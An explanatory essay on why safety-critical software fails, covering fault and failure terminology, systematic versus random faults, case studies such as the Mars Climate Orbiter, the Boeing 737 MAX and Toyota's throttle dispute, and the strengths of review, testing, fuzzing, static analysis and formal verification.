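# Why safety-critical software fails: development effort, unavoidable faults and error handling

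## What counts as a software failure, and the two explanations

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It runs railway signals, aircraft controls, medical devices, spacecraft and self-driving cars. Engineers have argued for decades about why it fails. One explanation is that people made mistakes in development that adequate effort would have prevented or caught. The other is that software this complex will always malfunction occasionally, and that some malfunctions would have happened despite any reasonable effort. Newspapers usually adopt the second explanation without argument by calling the malfunction a "glitch".

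Part of the disagreement is about words, because the two sides often use "bug", "error" and "failure" to mean different things.

### From defect to error to failure

In an invented example, a program controls a goods lift in a hospital. Each time the doors close, it reads a weight sensor in the floor once and stops the lift from moving if the load exceeds 2,000 kg. The sensor reports in steps of 10 kg, so it sends 2,000 kg as the number 200. The programmer stored that number in an eight-bit variable, which can hold only values from 0 to 255. When porters wheel in a heavy scanner, the load comes to 2,600 kg and the sensor sends 260. The variable wraps around to zero after 255, so it ends up holding 4. The program therefore calculates the load as 40 kg and starts the motor.

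The usual names for these steps come from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. The undersized variable is a defect, or fault, which is a flaw in requirements, design, code or hardware that can cause a wrong internal state. It lay dormant while loads stayed below 2,560 kg. The 4 stored in memory instead of 260 is an error, a wrong internal state of the running system. The failure occurs when the motor starts, because the lift should have refused the overload.

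Many errors never cause a failure. If a porter reopens the doors and takes out a crate before the motor starts, the next reading overwrites the 4, and nobody learns that it was there. If the lift has a separate mechanical switch that cuts the power when the floor sinks too far, the weighing program has failed but the lift as a whole has not, since the wrong result stays inside the larger system. Avižienis and colleagues add that systems often contain unintended redundancy (extra parts or copies that keep a service going), which can stop an error just as well as deliberate redundancy.

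They also measure failure against the system's purpose, not its written specification. If the specification had stated that no load would exceed 2,550 kg, the program would have met it, but the lift would still have failed because of a defect in the specification. Some failures are therefore open to dispute, because people may recognise that a behaviour was wrong only after they see its effects.

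The Entropic Thoughts blog essay *Software Never Fails* argues against using the word "failure" for software at all. A fan blade fails when it snaps, because it worked before that moment and not after, but the essay holds that a program has no such moment. It reviews several well-known losses, including the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, and argues that in each the software did exactly what its instructions specified. This is right about defects, and it fits the chain well enough, since the lift fails at a particular moment because of a flaw present since delivery.

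### Systematic and random faults

Safety standards build on the same contrast. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, sorts failures by their cause. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from some form of degradation in the hardware, according to the definition quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*. The commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, describes a systematic failure as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" (*systematic failure*, 2014). Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it. The faults behind the two kinds of failure take the same names. ISO 26262 adapts this scheme to road vehicles. Its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles —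 Functional safety* (2018), warns that growing complexity and software content raise the risk from both kinds of failure.

The lift's variable is a systematic fault. Replacing the computer with a new one of the same model would not fix it, and loading 2,600 kg would make it fail again. According to the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, repairing a systematic failure without modification usually leaves the cause in place, and deliberately applying the same conditions reproduces the failure (see its entry *Random Failure*). A worn weight sensor is different because replacing it fixes the problem. Nobody can predict the day a given sensor will wear out, but the failures follow a probability distribution, as the chip maker Microchip notes in *Abbreviations and Definitions*.

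A systematic fault can be hard to reproduce. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a race condition, in which two strands of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same moment. The fault may show up once in a million runs and look like chance, but it is systematic because only a change to the design removes it. Whether such software can be given a failure rate is a separate dispute. Hardware can have systematic faults too. Avižienis and colleagues point out that processors ship with design faults, which their makers list as "errata" for years afterwards.

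Bit flips fit the definitions badly. A bit flip can occur when a particle strikes a memory chip and turns a stored 0 into a 1 without damaging anything. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, objected that this is plainly random and yet hardly "degradation". The objection is fair, but in practice it makes sense to class bit flips as random hardware faults, because they occur at unpredictable times and no change to the program's logic prevents them. Morgan also asked how anyone could eliminate a systematic failure by documenting it. If a wrong instruction in a manual causes a failure, correcting the manual can end it.

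### The case for inadequate effort

The fullest attack on the word "glitch" is *What does it mean to say that code must work*, an essay in the trade magazine Electronic Design. The word normally suggests something minor that nobody could easily have avoided, but the essay cites news stories that used it for serious failures. One "glitch" led California to release hundreds of dangerous prisoners, and another wrecked the accounts of hundreds of thousands of customers at an English bank. The essay finds the same leniency toward software in a dictionary, which defines a glitch in a machine as a defect or malfunction but a glitch in a computer as any problem at all. Its author had also heard an eminent lawyer propose rewriting product liability law for software, on the grounds that reliable software was obviously impossible.

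The essay offers aircraft as a counterexample. Airborne software works well enough that passengers trust their lives to it, so the claim that nobody can write reliable software is false. The methods also exist: the aviation industry's DO-178 standard and, increasingly, formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. On this account, other industries lack the will to use these methods because their customers tolerate less reliable software. The essay asks only that software not be significantly less reliable than the other parts of the product.

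In the conference paper *Safety-Critical Design Techniques for Secure and Reliable Systems*, Robert Dewar argues the same point with a stronger claim about the accident record. He wrote that hardware failures on scheduled commercial flights had killed many people, while software bugs had killed none, as far as anyone could determine. Dewar worked for AdaCore, which sells tools for writing safety-critical software, and was open about favouring the company's programming language. The record has also become harder to interpret since then. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down, as its designers had specified. These crashes were not software failures if only coding mistakes count, but they were under the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, because the aircraft did not get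 the service it needed.

The moral side of the argument is older. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988) proposed that programmers say "error" instead of "bug". (Dijkstra's "error" is what the chain above calls a defect.) The word "bug" suggests that the defect crept in while the programmer wasn't looking, when in fact the programmer made it. He thought the new word would also change the standard, because a program with one bug passes for "almost correct", whereas a program with an error is just "wrong".

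This leaves open how much effort is adequate. The natural standard is the development and checking practice that engineers accept for that class of system at that time, but this standard falls when a whole industry is careless. The "glitch" essay includes its author's admission of having once told a judge, as an expert witness, that an operating system's many serious problems were standard practice in the industry. Avižienis and colleagues allow that a fault may have come from the incompetence of a person or a whole organisation, and expect that a board of inquiry or a court will often have to decide whether it did.

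### The case for unavoidable faults

The other side can start from the same lecture by Dijkstra. Most machines behave smoothly, so someone can test a hammer on the smallest and largest nails in a range and trust it for those in between. This doesn't work for a program, because changing a single bit can completely change what it does. A careful tester who tries the lift with overloads of 2,100 kg and 5,000 kg will see it refuse both, yet it will accept every load from 2,560 to 4,560 kg. It refuses 5,000 kg because that load, 500 in units of 10 kg, wraps round to 244, which is still above the limit of 200.

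Only the smallest programs can be tested on every case. A routine that takes in three 32-bit numbers and keeps a fourth in memory has 2^128 combinations of input and memory, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Running them all at a million tests a second would take about 10^25 years.

Dijkstra concluded from this that programmers should prove their programs correct, since a proof can cover all cases without testing any of them. For example, if you cut two opposite corners off a chessboard, you can prove without trying any arrangements that 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners were the same colour. The best reply, in Dewar's paper, is that a proof shows only that the program matches its specification, and the specification of a large program is itself a huge document that people wrote and may have got wrong.

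That gap matters a good deal if the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) is right that only a tiny proportion of failures come from coding bugs and that by far the largest group start in the requirements. The council also complained that good data on software failures hardly exist, so the proportion is best read as the judgement of experienced people. It thought complexity makes the designer's job harder because components interact in ways nobody anticipated and tight coupling lets one fault set off others. It concluded that there will always be some systems that even the latest methods cannot make dependable enough. But it thought a safety culture of meticulous attention to detail probably explained much of aviation's good record.

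Physical disturbances such as cosmic rays and solar flares can also corrupt a correct program on a sound chip. But Avižienis and colleagues observe that an outside disturbance usually needs some weakness inside the system before it can do harm. They count a lack of shielding as one such weakness, and someone may have left the shielding out to save money.

The argument from complexity and testing gives good reason to expect that a large program will still contain some defects after any practical amount of work. It does not show that the particular defect that hurt someone was impossible to find, though people often take it that way. One test at 2,600 kg, for example, would have exposed the defect in the lift. The opposite mistake is just as common after an accident. An inquiry finds that a simple check would have caught the defect, and people conclude that enough simple checks would have caught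 every defect.

### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate three questions: whether anyone could have prevented the defect, whether anyone could have predicted when it would act, and whether the system could have contained its effects. The lift's defect would have been easy to prevent. Nobody could usefully have predicted when it would act, because nobody knew when a porter would arrive with a scanner, although the outcome was certain once one did. The system could have contained the effects with a mechanical switch, or with a rule that rejects a reading of 40 kg when somebody has just wheeled a scanner through the doors. With bit flips, the designer can make them rarer but cannot rule them out, and can estimate how often they will happen but not when. The designer can often contain their effects by storing the data with enough redundancy to correct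 a wrong bit.

Calling a malfunction a "glitch" makes it sound as if nobody could have prevented it, just because it came without warning. People who blame development also make a mistake when they show that a defect was preventable and stop there. If one bad number can lead to an injury, something else is wrong with the system too.

Whether a fault is random or in the design affects what a designer should build. Random faults rarely occur in two computers at the same moment, so a spare computer helps protect against them. It doesn't protect against a design fault that both computers share. The safety consultancy exida warns in its entry *Systematic failure* that simple redundancy cannot prevent such failures. Two identical lift computers, for example, would both store 4, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

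## How defects get into safety-critical software

People may introduce a design fault while writing the requirements, agreeing how two parts will exchange data, adapting old code for a new product, or writing the program. A test might then expose the fault, if anyone runs it. It matters where most faults are introduced, because a team that puts more effort into coding will still implement any mistakes in the requirements.

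### Errors found before launch

The best-known figures come from Voyager and Galileo, two NASA programmes that sent spacecraft to the outer planets. Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993) studied the software errors that engineers found late, during integration and system testing. *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, gives the total as 387. Lutz classed 209 of these errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

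Lutz traced these back in three steps, from the fault in the program to the human error that produced it, then to the weakness in the project that made the error likely. For the hospital lift, the program fault would be the undersized variable. The human error might be that the programmer mistook the lift's 2,000 kg limit for the largest weight the sensor could report, and the project weakness might be that nobody passed on the sensor's data sheet.

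Behavioural faults, in which the software has the right function but performs it wrongly, made up 52% of the safety-related faults on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. Operating faults occurred when programmers left out something the software needed to do, often a check that incoming data made sense. Conditional faults were nearly always wrong values in a condition or limit, and 73% of them were safety-related. Interface faults were errors in how the software interacted with other parts of the system.

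Lutz found that most of the faults that did not involve interfaces arose because someone had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of these cases, a requirement was missing altogether. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them, often between programmers and the systems engineers responsible for the whole spacecraft. Errors that posed no danger more often started in the design phase.

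Programmers had presumably fixed many of their coding mistakes before anyone assembled the system, so the errors Lutz counted would lean toward misunderstandings that a programmer can't see from inside one module. Lutz also counted only errors that testing caught, and these may differ from the ones that cause accidents.

Other NASA evidence only partly agrees. NASA (2013) describes a review of spacecraft software that traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of a function or interface rather than to coding errors. Software now touches almost every part of a spacecraft, and by final assembly it is usually the only part that engineers can still change, so they use it to work around hardware problems. But NASA (2016), a set of slides on faults in mission software, shows that coding, interface and integration faults are about as common as, or more common than, requirements and design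 faults. The slides conflict with Lutz less than they seem to, because they group interface faults with coding faults, whereas Lutz traced interface faults to information that one team had not given another. The slides also count departures from the specification in general, while Lutz's finding is about the dangerous ones.

Defects also enter after delivery. The National Research Council cites a US Food and Drug Administration study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. The agency blamed 242 of them on software, and in 192 of those the defect had entered during maintenance, when someone changed a program already in use.

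Writing better requirements at the start would help only up to a point. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, observed that engineers of complicated systems keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. Some gaps in requirements are mundane. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, recount that some older women in the UK missed their final invitation to breast cancer screening because the national specification and the computer system defined age differently.

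### Lost spacecraft

Leveson compared five spacecraft accidents from the late 1990s, including the explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket. All five missions were uncrewed, but each depended on its software as completely as an airliner does.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander most likely crashed because of a missing requirement. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to signal touchdown, and the sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not include it, so the programmers did not account for it. The program probably registered the false signals as a landing. When it began to use the sensor data, 40 metres up, it shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

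The Mars Climate Orbiter came too close to Mars because a file on the ground gave thruster data in English units where the navigation software expected metric ones. The developers said they had started from the code of an earlier Mars mission. That code included the conversion factor, 4.45, but it was buried in an equation with no comment to explain it. The new spacecraft had a different thruster, and the developers lost the factor when they put in the new equation. The acceptance test didn't reveal this, because someone had worked out the expected answers by hand and made the same mistake. Leveson also cites a journalist's report that nobody had specified the units. The official investigators, whom Dr. Dobb's quotes, found that an interface specification existed but that the team had not used it properly. They also saw no sign of end-to-end testing, which would have run the whole chain from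 thruster data to trajectory.

The loss of a Milstar military satellite began when an engineer mistyped a filter constant in the software of the Centaur upper stage. With the wrong constant, the filter reduced the measured roll rate to zero, and the stage lost control and left the satellite in a useless orbit. The filter was unnecessary, but the project had kept it for "consistency". Before launch, the software reported a roll rate of zero when it should have detected the Earth's rotation. A guidance engineer noticed and left a voicemail, but the engineers who had specified the constant never spoke to her directly. The test facilities could have run the actual flight constants, but nobody understood the whole process well enough to notice that no test used them.

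In each of these three cases, a check that was ordinary at the time would have exposed the defect. For example, Leveson notes that a standard interface specification usually describes how a sensor's signals behave. She looks to the organisations to explain why the defects were missed. In all five accidents, people had become complacent about software after earlier successes, and one engineering group lacked information that another had. Responsibility was so spread out that investigators could not find a single person in charge of the software process on the Centaur project. The accident reports that discuss how staff reported problems describe people using email or voicemail instead of the formal system.

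Leveson did not compare the failed missions with successful ones from the same years, which may have had the same overworked staff and unread messages. Her study is therefore better evidence of how these defects got through than of how much any one factor raises the odds of an accident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two 737 MAX crashes, the defect was in the requirements. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. The company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX feel the same to pilots as the older 737 (Fortune, 2020). A vane on the fuselage measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. If the pilots used their trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset itself and,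 if the reading was still high five seconds later, pushed the nose down again.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. In both crashes that sensor gave a false high reading, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. FAA (2021), a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

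The MCAS code matched its detailed specification, but the system may not have met Boeing's broader requirements for it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, has a section headed "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements".

The unsafe requirement arose partly because Boeing changed what MCAS was for. Boeing first designed the system for steep turns at high speed, and later adapted it to reduce the nose's tendency to rise at low speed. In the process, the most it could move the tail at one time rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators and NASA experts, described this in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) as a relatively benign system becoming "much more aggressive". The panel asked whether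 poor communication had kept people from dealing with the consequences.

The design also relied on pilots to recognise the malfunction and correct it quickly. Federal guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". According to CBS News, six internal Boeing reports mentioned this finding over several years, but the company did not tell the regulator or the airlines, and no rule required it to. In 2016 one engineer asked about repeated activation, and another employee questioned the reliance on a single sensor.

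The Joint Authorities Technical Review gave a mixed answer on whether accepted practice would have caught the flaw. Methods already existed for examining how systems interact with each other and with the crew, but in some cases Boeing and the FAA did not apply them, or applied them only in part. Some of the official guidance was also out of date, including the guidance on pilots' reaction times, so a company could have followed it exactly and still built a dangerous aircraft. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took as evidence that the regulations were flawed.

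Hindsight makes the warnings look more obvious than they were. The committee's staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and knew what to look for. In a programme of that size, people will raise many concerns about things that never go wrong, so the fact that somebody once asked the right question is weak evidence of negligence. But asking "what happens if this sensor fails?" doesn't require hindsight, since it is about the first question in a safety analysis. Business Jet Traveler reports that the Indonesian investigators of the first crash also listed maintenance lapses and poor crew coordination among nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Boeing set off the chain of events, but the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

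### Warsaw, Starliner and Toyota

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. Using reverse thrust or spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) in flight can be fatal, so the A320's software blocked both until the aircraft was on the ground. For the spoilers, "on the ground" meant a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear leg, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust needed the load on both legs. The crew expected a crosswind and came in fast with the right wing low, which is normal technique, but by then the wind was mostly behind them. The right wheels touched first and slid on the water without spinning up. The left wheels touched down about nine seconds later, and only then did the spoilers and reverse thrust start to work.

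The software followed its requirements here too. Polish investigators mostly blamed the crew's decisions, but also noted that the aircraft's logic had delayed the braking. This flaw would have been harder to catch than the one in MCAS, because the rule protected against a real danger and worked on ordinary landings. Someone would have had to think of a light, one-sided touchdown on standing water. Pilots who routinely land in crosswinds might well have done so if the designers had asked them.

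A flaw that was unforeseeable in one decade can be negligent to miss in the next. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies nine of 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 (16%) as problems that the project could not have discovered with reasonable effort. One is the 2012 crash of a Russian Tu-204 airliner in Moscow, in which, as in Warsaw, the two main landing gear legs did not compress together and the braking devices did not deploy. The Warsaw accident makes it hard to call that problem unknowable. Another is the 737 MAX, but that classification is hard to reconcile with the questions Boeing's own staff had asked. Prokop acknowledges that the category is "highly subjective".

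In December 2019 Boeing's Starliner capsule flew to orbit without a crew on its first test flight. Starliner was supposed to set its clock from the Atlas V rocket that carried it, but it read the time too early in the countdown, so its clock was 11 hours off. After separation it fired its thrusters as if it were in a different part of the mission and used so much fuel that it could not reach the International Space Station. While it was in orbit, engineers searched the rest of the software and found a second serious defect. If they had not corrected it, the discarded service module might have struck the capsule before re-entry.

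Boeing had tested the capsule's software together with the rocket's, but ended the test when the two separated. The company's programme manager later acknowledged that a longer test would have shown the capsule missing its engine burn. Prokop counts this defect as one the project could reasonably have found. That judgement relies little on hindsight, because the investigators of the Mars Climate Orbiter had complained about missing end-to-end tests twenty years earlier.

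In the Toyota dispute, the two sides disagree about whether the software failed. Around 2009, many American drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own. The US road safety regulator asked NASA engineers to examine the electronic throttle, and in 2011 they said they had found no electronic defect that could explain the reported cases of dangerous acceleration. The regulator recognised only two causes, both mechanical: floor mats that trapped the accelerator pedal, and pedals that stuck. NASA's engineers added that their finding did not vindicate the system, because no realistic amount of analysis could prove such complex software free of errors.

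Lawyers for the victims of a 2007 Camry crash then hired the software experts Michael Barr and Philip Koopman, and Barr's team spent far longer with the source code. Barr told an Oklahoma jury in 2013 that a single flipped bit in memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle and ran several of the safety checks on it. The monitor meant to detect that the task had stopped could miss it. Koopman criticised the program's thousands of global variables, which are values that any part of a program can alter. Toyota had blamed the driver, but the jury found against the company, which settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

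NASA's findings and the experts' are compatible. Barr showed that the throttle could stick open in this way, but not that it had done so in the Camry, since a flipped bit leaves no trace after the engine is off. The experts had the better case on the narrower question of accepted practice. The car industry had published guidelines for safety-critical code in the 1990s, and engineers knew well before the 2005 Camry that a fault should not be able to disable both a function and its safeguards. A jury can reasonably conclude from this that the software was badly made, but it remains uncertain whether the software caused the crash.

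### Accidents as normal

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so more careful work would not prevent them all. Complexity means that the parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. Perrow thought managers could not solve the problem by reorganising, because the two properties require opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, since a small mishap can spread fast, but complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot who understand what is going on.

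A false alarm in 1979 was the kind of event Perrow had in mind. American missile-warning computers reported a large Soviet attack after data from a training tape got into the system at the same time as a brief circuit failure at a ground station. Leveson applies Perrow's two properties to software and finds some sign of them in all five spacecraft accidents. Software has almost no physical limits on its complexity. Leveson also lists avoidable mistakes in the same accidents, so an accident can fit Perrow's description and still have been preventable.

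Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that Perrow and his main rivals both begin their analysis too late. The rivals study "high reliability organisations" such as nuclear aircraft carriers and credit their safety to training and culture. In Ding's view, writers who apply either theory to military software study the system in service and neglect how the military bought it and how contractors built it. American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers fix the requirements first, then design, build and test in sequence. Operators give feedback near the end, when changing the concept costs too much. They then find confusing displays and hazards that nobody has the money to remove.

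Ding's main example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correct data showing the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display didn't show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings and calculate it themselves during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s, without success. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the specification in one meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official investigation report does not mention RCA.

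Hindsight may have influenced Jaffe's memory, but there is also evidence from before the disaster. Three weeks after it, the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, published a critical report on the testing of Aegis, based on interviews it had finished months earlier. The auditors listed many limitations in the tests, and later critics added that crews could often guess when and where a test threat would appear.

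Perrow's theory explains part of these cases. By one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and its old number passed to an American aircraft that was coming in to land. When the captain's team asked about the old number, they got information about the wrong aeroplane. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries placed close together produced false missile tracks, which contributed to the shooting down of an American fighter. But the Patriot's difficulty in telling friendly aircraft from enemies had already shown up in training exercises, so it was not a surprise. Ding's test is a good one, because calling an accident "normal" explains little if people knew about the hazard and could have fixed it. A defender of Perrow could reply that a complex system produces more known hazards than anyone can fix, and Ding does not really answer this.

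Ding has little positive evidence. His example is planning software that an Air Force unit called Kessel Run developed with constant feedback from users. It coped with the Kabul airlift of 2021 after engineers patched it within 12 hours. The airlift lasted 17 days, and Ding concedes that a mistake there would have had milder consequences than one in a weapon. He also doubts that developers should do without a fixed specification for something like nuclear command and control. This brings him closer to Leveson, who wants more complete specifications. Both want programmers to hear in time from the people who know how a system will behave in use.

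### Effort in the wrong place

Some of these projects put in too little effort. The office responsible for the Titan rocket and its Centaur stage had halved its support for monitoring software development since 1994, because it considered the software mature. On SOHO, a solar observatory that controllers lost contact with in 1998, NASA had replaced a full-time operations director with someone who spent less than a tenth of their time on the job.

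But the Centaur's software also went through plenty of checking. A separate team independently verified it, but with default values instead of the flight constants. Quality assurance staff confirmed that the form listing the constants had all the proper signatures. Spending more hours on either check would not have revealed the wrong constant. The National Research Council similarly complained that developers of dependable software in general do far more reviewing, documenting and testing than other developers, but use much the same underlying methods.

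Prokop reports that in 40% of the 55 incidents, the software lacked code that would have averted the problem, whereas only 18% involved programming errors in the traditional sense. A team that tests a program against its requirements will not notice missing code if the requirements don't call for it. To find the omission, someone has to feed the system unexpected inputs or run it under conditions as close as possible to real use.

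The 737 MAX went through almost five years of certification. Under the rule for modified aircraft, Boeing had to show that the changed parts and the areas they affected were safe, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had followed that process. The rule worked well for separate changes but did not require anyone to analyse how all of them would interact in the whole aircraft, with a crew on board.

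## What more development effort removes, and what it leaves

Developers look for defects in four main ways: reviewing documents and code, running tests, using a tool to analyse the code without running it, and proving that the program meets its specification. Each method finds some kinds of defect easily and almost never finds others, so the value of an extra month's work depends on which method developers spend it on.

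### How each method finds defects

In a review, people read the requirements, design or code to look for mistakes. Review is the best of the four at finding missing requirements, because a reader may know things that aren't in the documents. A porter who read the requirements for the hospital lift might have asked what happens when a ward moves its scanner. But a reader who shares the programmer's mistaken assumption will probably miss the defect.

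A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right ones, so somebody has to know the right ones. Fuzzing, or randomised testing, gets round part of this problem. A fuzzer feeds the program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for plainly wrong behaviour, such as a crash. If a fuzzer tried random loads of up to 5,000 kg on the lift, about 40% of them would fall in the range that the lift wrongly accepts. (Someone would still have to tell the fuzzer about the 2,000 kg limit, since an overloaded lift doesn't crash the program.)

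Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes working mainly on formal methods for twelve years before turning to fuzzing, which found real bugs in programs of millions of lines. But fuzzing can't guarantee that it has found every bug, and a defect that few inputs trigger takes a great many tests to find. According to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, a tester needs about 5,000 tests without a failure to claim, with 99% confidence, that a program fails on no more than one input in a thousand. If testing finds ten bugs, the tester needs closer to 20,000 further tests without a failure, because finding bugs is evidence that there are more.

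A static analysis tool works out from the code what values each variable could hold. For the lift, it could warn that the program stores a sensor reading that may exceed 255 in a variable too small for it. Such tools usually ignore some detail to keep the calculation manageable, so they also warn about things that can never happen. A team that gets hundreds of false alarms may stop reading them. The tool also cannot check whether 2,000 kg was the right limit.

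Formal verification would express the lift's rule as arithmetic. If n is the sensor's number, a load of 2,600 kg gives n = 260. The motor must stay off whenever n is above 200, but the program keeps only the remainder when n is divided by 256 and starts the motor if that remainder is 200 or less. A proof would have to show that whenever n is above 200, the remainder is too. This is false at n = 256, where the remainder is 0. An automatic prover could report 256 as a counterexample, so nobody would have to guess which loads to test.

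### A simple model of removal

If each stage of checking removes a fixed share of the defects that reach it, then

defects left = N × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₖ)

where N is the number of defects that people introduced and r₁ to rₖ are the shares that the stages remove. Suppose a project introduces 1,000 defects. Review removes 60% of them, static analysis removes 50% of the rest, and testing removes 50% of what remains after that. This leaves 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100 defects. A fourth stage that removes half would leave 50.

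The first stage removed 600 defects and the fourth only 50, though the fourth may have taken just as much effort. Reducing 1,000 defects to one takes about ten stages that each remove half. The model therefore partly supports both sides of the dispute, since more effort always removes more defects but no finite number of such stages removes them all.

The multiplication works only if the defects that escape one stage are no harder than average for the next to catch, which is rarely true. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 defects come from a misunderstanding shared by the reviewers, analysts and testers, so no stage can catch them. A stage that would remove 60% of the full 1,000 must then catch 75% of the other 800, and one that would remove 50% must catch 62.5% of them. After three stages, 28 of those 800 remain, so the total is 228 defects instead of 100. The fourth stage reduces it only to 211.

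Such shared blind spots do occur. Bernardi and colleagues cite a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that got through extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing. Amazon's engineers eventually found it with formal methods. Adding a new kind of check is therefore often more useful than repeating an old one. Stages with different blind spots can even do better than the multiplication predicts.

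The model also leaves out the defects that people add while fixing old ones, and it counts a defect that causes a misspelt message the same as one that causes a radiation overdose.

One way to estimate a stage's removal rate is to plant known defects and count how many it finds. In 2018, a group at Warwick University planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six functions from real car software. Three people then looked for errors separately, one by manual review, one with the commercial tool Simulink Design Verifier, and one with Modelworks, which relies on formal methods. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, report that each found all 48 errors, and that Modelworks also found a 49th that nobody had planted. They report that Modelworks saved 60–80% of the time, and that in one case the work fell from 52 hours to 10.

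Tudor's company, D-RisQ, makes Modelworks. Even at face value, the trial is evidence only about speed. It can't show that formal methods find more of the planted errors, because manual review found them all. Planted errors may also be easier to find than those a team makes without noticing. Only one person used each method, so some of the difference in speed could come from the people, although a second company repeated one of the exercises with three other people and got similar results.

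### What the greatest efforts achieved

The best-known example of software developed with very high effort but without full formal proof is the flight software of NASA's Space Shuttle. Charles Fishman's 1996 magazine article *They Write the Right Stuff* describes the group that wrote it. The program had about 420,000 lines, and its last three versions had one known error each. Fishman estimated that a commercial program of similar complexity would have had 5,000 errors. About 260 people worked on the software, at a cost of $35 million a year.

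The group separated its programmers from its verifiers, and the two sides competed to find errors first. For each error, staff recorded how it got in and why earlier checks missed it, then changed the process that let it through. Fishman reported that the group found 85% of its errors before formal testing and 99.9% before delivery. Of every 1,000 errors, then, 150 reached formal testing and one reached NASA. These are the group's own figures, and they cover only errors that somebody eventually noticed. Few other teams have a single customer and decades to improve one program.

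seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which keeps the programs running on a computer apart from one another. Its developers proved in 2009 that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. For every step the code can take from one state to another, they had to show a matching step in the specification. Most of the labour went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. According to Donaldson, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the proof development about 200,000 lines.

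Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and student projects had found 16 of them before the proof of the C code began in earnest, and the proof work found the other 144. The comparison is unfair to testing, because nobody had tested the code as thoroughly as aircraft software is tested. The group estimated that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and thought a repeat would take fewer than ten. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, puts the cost at about 12 person-years, or $350 per line. This is well below the $1,000 per line that the seL4 group quotes as a rule of thumb for conventional high-level security certification.

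A proof also needs maintenance. Donaldson notes that after the team added one feature to seL4, repairing the proofs took about a person-year. The company Proofcraft (2026) completed the kernel's security proofs for 64-bit ARM processors only in August 2026. Larger programs are harder to prove correct because proof effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as long would need about a hundred times the work, unless the designers can split the program into parts with simple interfaces and prove each part separately.

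Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, provide the clearest comparison between proved and unproved code. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program does. The compiler itself is about 6,000 of the development's 42,000 lines, and the proof is 32,000. Bernardi and colleagues report that Airbus used CompCert to cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

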